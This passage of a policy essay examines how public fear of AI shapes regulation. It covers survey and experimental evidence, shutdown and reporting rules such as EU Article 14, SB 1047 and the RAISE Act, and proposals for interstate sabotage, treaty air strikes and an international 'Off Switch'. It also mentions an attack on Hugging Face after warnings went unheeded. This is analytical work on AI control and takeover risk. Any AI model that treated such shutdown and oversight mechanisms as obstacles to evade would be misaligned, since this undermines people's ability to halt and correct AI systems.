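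These differences are large for an opinion survey, but they do not show that fear produces support for bans. A person who dislikes technology companies might give alarmed answers to both sets of questions. In the Corion experiments, which varied the threat directly, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm but did not change support for bans. The survey questions also don't distinguish a machine with hostile aims from a person using a machine to do harm, so someone worried about a robot revolt and someone worried about AI-designed weapons could give identical answers.

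With other answers held constant, people who trusted government more showed stronger support for both slowing and banning AI. Without that adjustment, trust in government had almost no relationship to support for either policy. People who trust government also tend to trust AI companies and AI itself, and those forms of trust go with less support for restrictions. Greater trust in government would not necessarily lead voters to want tighter rules.

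The survey doesn't show whether people would worry less if the danger fell. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe two experiments in which the probability of harm had little or no effect on people's fear. In one, when cancer from arsenic in drinking water was described vividly, the amount people would pay to remove the risk did not change even when the risk was ten times higher. In the other, people asked for about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

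The people in these experiments responded to the severity of the harm (H in the stopping rule) and largely ignored its probability (p). Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments do the same under public pressure. Neglecting probability can also make people too calm. Sunstein (2002) notes in *Probability Neglect* that they may treat a risk as nonexistent even when the chance of harm over a lifetime is far from trivial.

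### Loss of control and the wish for hierarchy

Fear of machines may affect the kind of institutions people want as well as how much regulation they want. According to compensatory control theory, people who feel they have lost control of their lives look for order elsewhere, for instance in a clear chain of command. *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, by the psychologist Feng Yu and four colleagues, applies the theory to robots in three experiments with a total of 1,128 Chinese participants.

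In the first experiment that Dolan (2026) describes in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort*, 270 people read either an article about robots taking over human work or one that called robots a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred stricter hierarchies.

In the second experiment, 400 people read one of the same articles and then wrote about either a time they were in control or an ordinary routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine. Restoring people's sense of control removed the effect, which is stronger evidence for the theory than the correlation in the first experiment.

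The third experiment is the most relevant to regulation. Its 458 participants watched videos of robots that either easily moved boxes, opened doors and held conversations, or struggled with these tasks. They then read a made-up essay that described society either as well prepared for AI, with sound laws, or as disorderly and unprepared. Watching capable robots increased participants' preference for hierarchy only if they read the essay about disorder.

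Yu concludes that reliable governance of robots could prevent the reaction, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that reading about good laws prevents it for a few minutes. Dolan gives no effect sizes, so the change might be too small to matter in an election. The experiments measured people's preference for hierarchy, specifically in workplaces in the last one, and did not measure their views on who should control AI. Yu also warns that people in China accept unequal rankings relatively readily, and that people elsewhere may react differently.

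Earlier experiments without robots offer partial support. Justin Friesen found that people preferred hierarchy more after he threatened their sense of control. The effect reversed when he presented a hierarchy as unstructured, so people seem to have wanted order more than rank. In *The Influence of Perceived Robot Threat on Workplace Objectification*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) link the perceived threat of robots to a weaker sense of control, and link that in turn to treating colleagues as objects.

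But people who lose control do not always turn to established authority. *Political change as group-based control* reports five experiments in the context of economic or political crises. In four, people whose sense of control was threatened became less willing to support traditional parties. The exception was in Spain during a political deadlock, when change must have seemed out of reach. A public alarmed by AI might therefore give a regulator more power or turn against it for failing, depending on whether people think the regulator can act.

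### Stop functions, reports and threats of force

A nurse, a company or a foreign air force can have the power to stop an AI system. These arrangements differ in who may act, on what evidence, whether anyone can undo the act, and who reviews it afterwards.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. A safe state matters for a machine that would be dangerous if it froze. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on automation.

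Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a more drastic requirement, SB 1047, which did not become law. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, ending the training and every copy under its control. It would also have had to write down in advance when it would do this, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not require developers to shut down copies that other people held, so Rucker's objection to Gibson's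 shotgun applies here too.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The following year he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require them to build a shutdown capability.

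New York's RAISE Act also relies on information, requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A regulator can learn from these reports that several companies have had the same failure, which none of them could see alone, but the reports cannot stop a dangerous model by themselves.

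On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on the most advanced AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. An auditor may still notice what managers have missed, but a company can ignore findings it dislikes without legal penalty.

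Other proposals rely on force between states. Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang call theirs Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to damage.

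In a 2023 essay for Time magazine, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with limits on computing power that would also apply to governments and armies. He wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it, and should fear a war less than a violation. He was describing how states should enforce a treaty, and his proposal does not justify violence by individuals, such as the attack on Sam Altman's home.

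In the MIRI report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an international "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to monitor AI development everywhere and halt it when governments agree to. The table compares the arrangements. Its last three rows describe proposals, and SB 1047 never became law.

| Arrangement | Who can act | On what evidence | Can anyone undo it? | Who reviews it |
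|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 stop function | The person overseeing the system | What they see while it runs | Usually, by restarting | National authorities check the design, seldom a single stop |
| SB 1047 full shutdown | The developer | Conditions it wrote in advance | Yes, if it keeps the model | Outside auditors and the state attorney general |
| RAISE Act report | The developer | A serious incident | Nothing to undo | A state office |
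| White House accord | The company | Its own controls and audits | Yes | Its board and an external auditor |
| International Off Switch | Governments acting together | Monitoring of AI development | Yes, by lifting the halt | Not settled |
| Mutual sabotage | Any rival state | Intelligence about a project | Partly after a cyberattack, not after a strike | Nobody |
| Treaty with air strikes | States in the treaty | Signs of a forbidden data centre | No | Nobody named |

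The ways of controlling AI that do the most damage when someone is mistaken also have the weakest evidence and the least review. A nurse who stops a diagnostic system for no good reason delays a few patients, and her colleagues can ask her why. A state that bombs a data centre by mistake kills people and may start a war, and it will not publish the intelligence it acted on.

The mutual sabotage plan also has the problem that Jervis found in armies. Rivals have to guess at intentions, because a data centre that trains a medical model looks much like one that trains a weapon. Barnett and Scher add that projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but little enough that rival states could still see inside and sabotage the projects. The right level of security may also change from one year to the next. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under the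 threat of sabotage and low under the Off Switch. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour the Off Switch and doubt the sabotage plan, and nobody has tested either plan.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest ways to make sabotage less dangerous. States would agree on the steps by which a dispute may escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. If states could agree on all of that, they would already have much of what Barnett and Scher's Off Switch needs. The strongest point in favour of the sabotage plan is that it can begin without agreement. Frightened states may resort to sabotage anyway, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

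### How fear can spoil a design

Any power to shut down a faulty system depends on someone reporting the fault. Staff who expect a report to end their project have a reason to call the fault a glitch, or to wait and see if it happens again. Suppose they notice 20 faults a year, two of them dangerous. If each report brings a month's shutdown and this leads staff to report only half the faults, one dangerous fault stays hidden on average and the company loses ten months of work. If each report brings a one-day stop and staff report everything, managers hear about both dangerous faults and the company loses 20 days of work.

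Cruise told its regulators too little, and Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings. These findings are consistent with fear of a shutdown but don't prove it. American aviation tries to remove the fear by separating reports from punishment. Pilots who promptly report an unintended violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection excludes crimes and accidents. Leniency lets some careless people off. For AI, it would make most sense for near misses, where a regulator gains more from knowing about the fault than from punishing it.

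Frightened people may also reach for a permanent remedy when a temporary one would do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. Leaving it running would do harm worth 2,000 if it is, and deleting it would waste 100 whether it is or not. The operator could instead pause it at a cost of 5, test it, and delete it only if the tests find something. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous systems and never condemn a safe one, the average costs are:

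| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Keep running it | 200 |
| Delete it at once | 100 |
| Pause, test, then decide | 34 |

Pausing leads to a loss of 5 from the pause itself, an average loss of 9 from deleting the systems that fail the tests, and a loss of 20 from the dangerous systems that the tests miss. Pausing is much better here because the operator gets information before she does something she can't undo.

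Deleting at once becomes the better choice if the tests catch fewer than about 55% of dangerous systems, or if a dangerous system has more than about a 39% chance of doing its harm during the pause. Yudkowsky's case for drastic measures relies on assumptions like these. He argues that a superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and that people would have to get its design right at the first critical attempt. Anyone who accepts this should not expect a pause and some tests to be enough. His critics need to dispute these assumptions rather than call him frightened.

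False alarms weaken an institution by making its staff pay less attention to warnings. If developers had to report every odd chatbot answer to a state office, officials would soon stop reading the reports closely. The RAISE Act avoids some of this problem by requiring reports only of serious incidents, but developers then decide which incidents to call serious.

Public warnings can also lose their effect through repetition. If a campaigner predicts extinction with every new model, listeners cannot tell which models are more dangerous than the ones before. The campaigner can correctly reply that humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about systems far more capable than today's. But this also means that experience cannot confirm the warning in time, so listeners have to judge it by the reasons behind it.

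*Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) argues that nobody can take precautions against everything, because each precaution creates its own risks. People overlook this when one risk is much easier to picture than the others. For example, a death caused by a diagnostic system makes the news, but if the system is shut down, it is hard even to identify the patients whose illnesses doctors then find too late. SB 1047's instruction to consider critical infrastructure was an attempt to make shutdown decisions account for such losses.

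Kuran and Sunstein would protect officials from public panics through measures including cost-benefit analysis, review by outside scientists and a public database of information about risks. They would also insulate civil servants more from popular demands for new rules. In AI policy, however, officials who stop listening to the public could end up listening mainly to the industry, because much of the knowledge about advanced models is inside the companies that sell them.

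### The case for acting on fear

OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings it had before July 2026 is the best evidence that too little fear can do harm. More alarm within the company might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if it had led someone to stop the tests. The availability campaigns that Kuran and Sunstein describe can help in such cases, because a danger that experts know about may get no attention until outsiders start to worry.

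The most serious argument for acting before there is proof is that institutions may not get the chance to learn from an AI accident. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes, which works only if people survive to apply the lessons. If an AI system could do harm that nobody recovers from, a rule written after the accident would come too late. Fear of such harm could lead institutions to act beforehand, when there is no accident report to prompt them.

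Sunstein and Zeckhauser's experiments are the best reason to resist that argument. If people are as alarmed by a 1% chance as by a certainty, we can't infer from the strength of their fear how likely the danger is. The argument could also justify emergency powers against any catastrophe that somebody can describe vividly, however improbable. If a legislature took precautions against all of them, those precautions would do great harm.

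The two arguments conflict more over using safeguards than over building them. A stop function, an incident office or a way to monitor data centres costs little compared with halting AI development, so even a small chance of disaster may justify having one ready. Salib and Goldstein argue similarly that legal rights for AI systems would work best if people granted them before the systems became dangerous. Halting development is expensive, so a government should require stronger evidence to do it than to build the safeguards.

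Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt their warnings should want humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to. But this ability carries risks even when nobody uses it. An organisation that could halt AI everywhere could also decide who may have it, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium under their own plan. Governments that built an international Off Switch would therefore need a way to overrule whoever controlled it.
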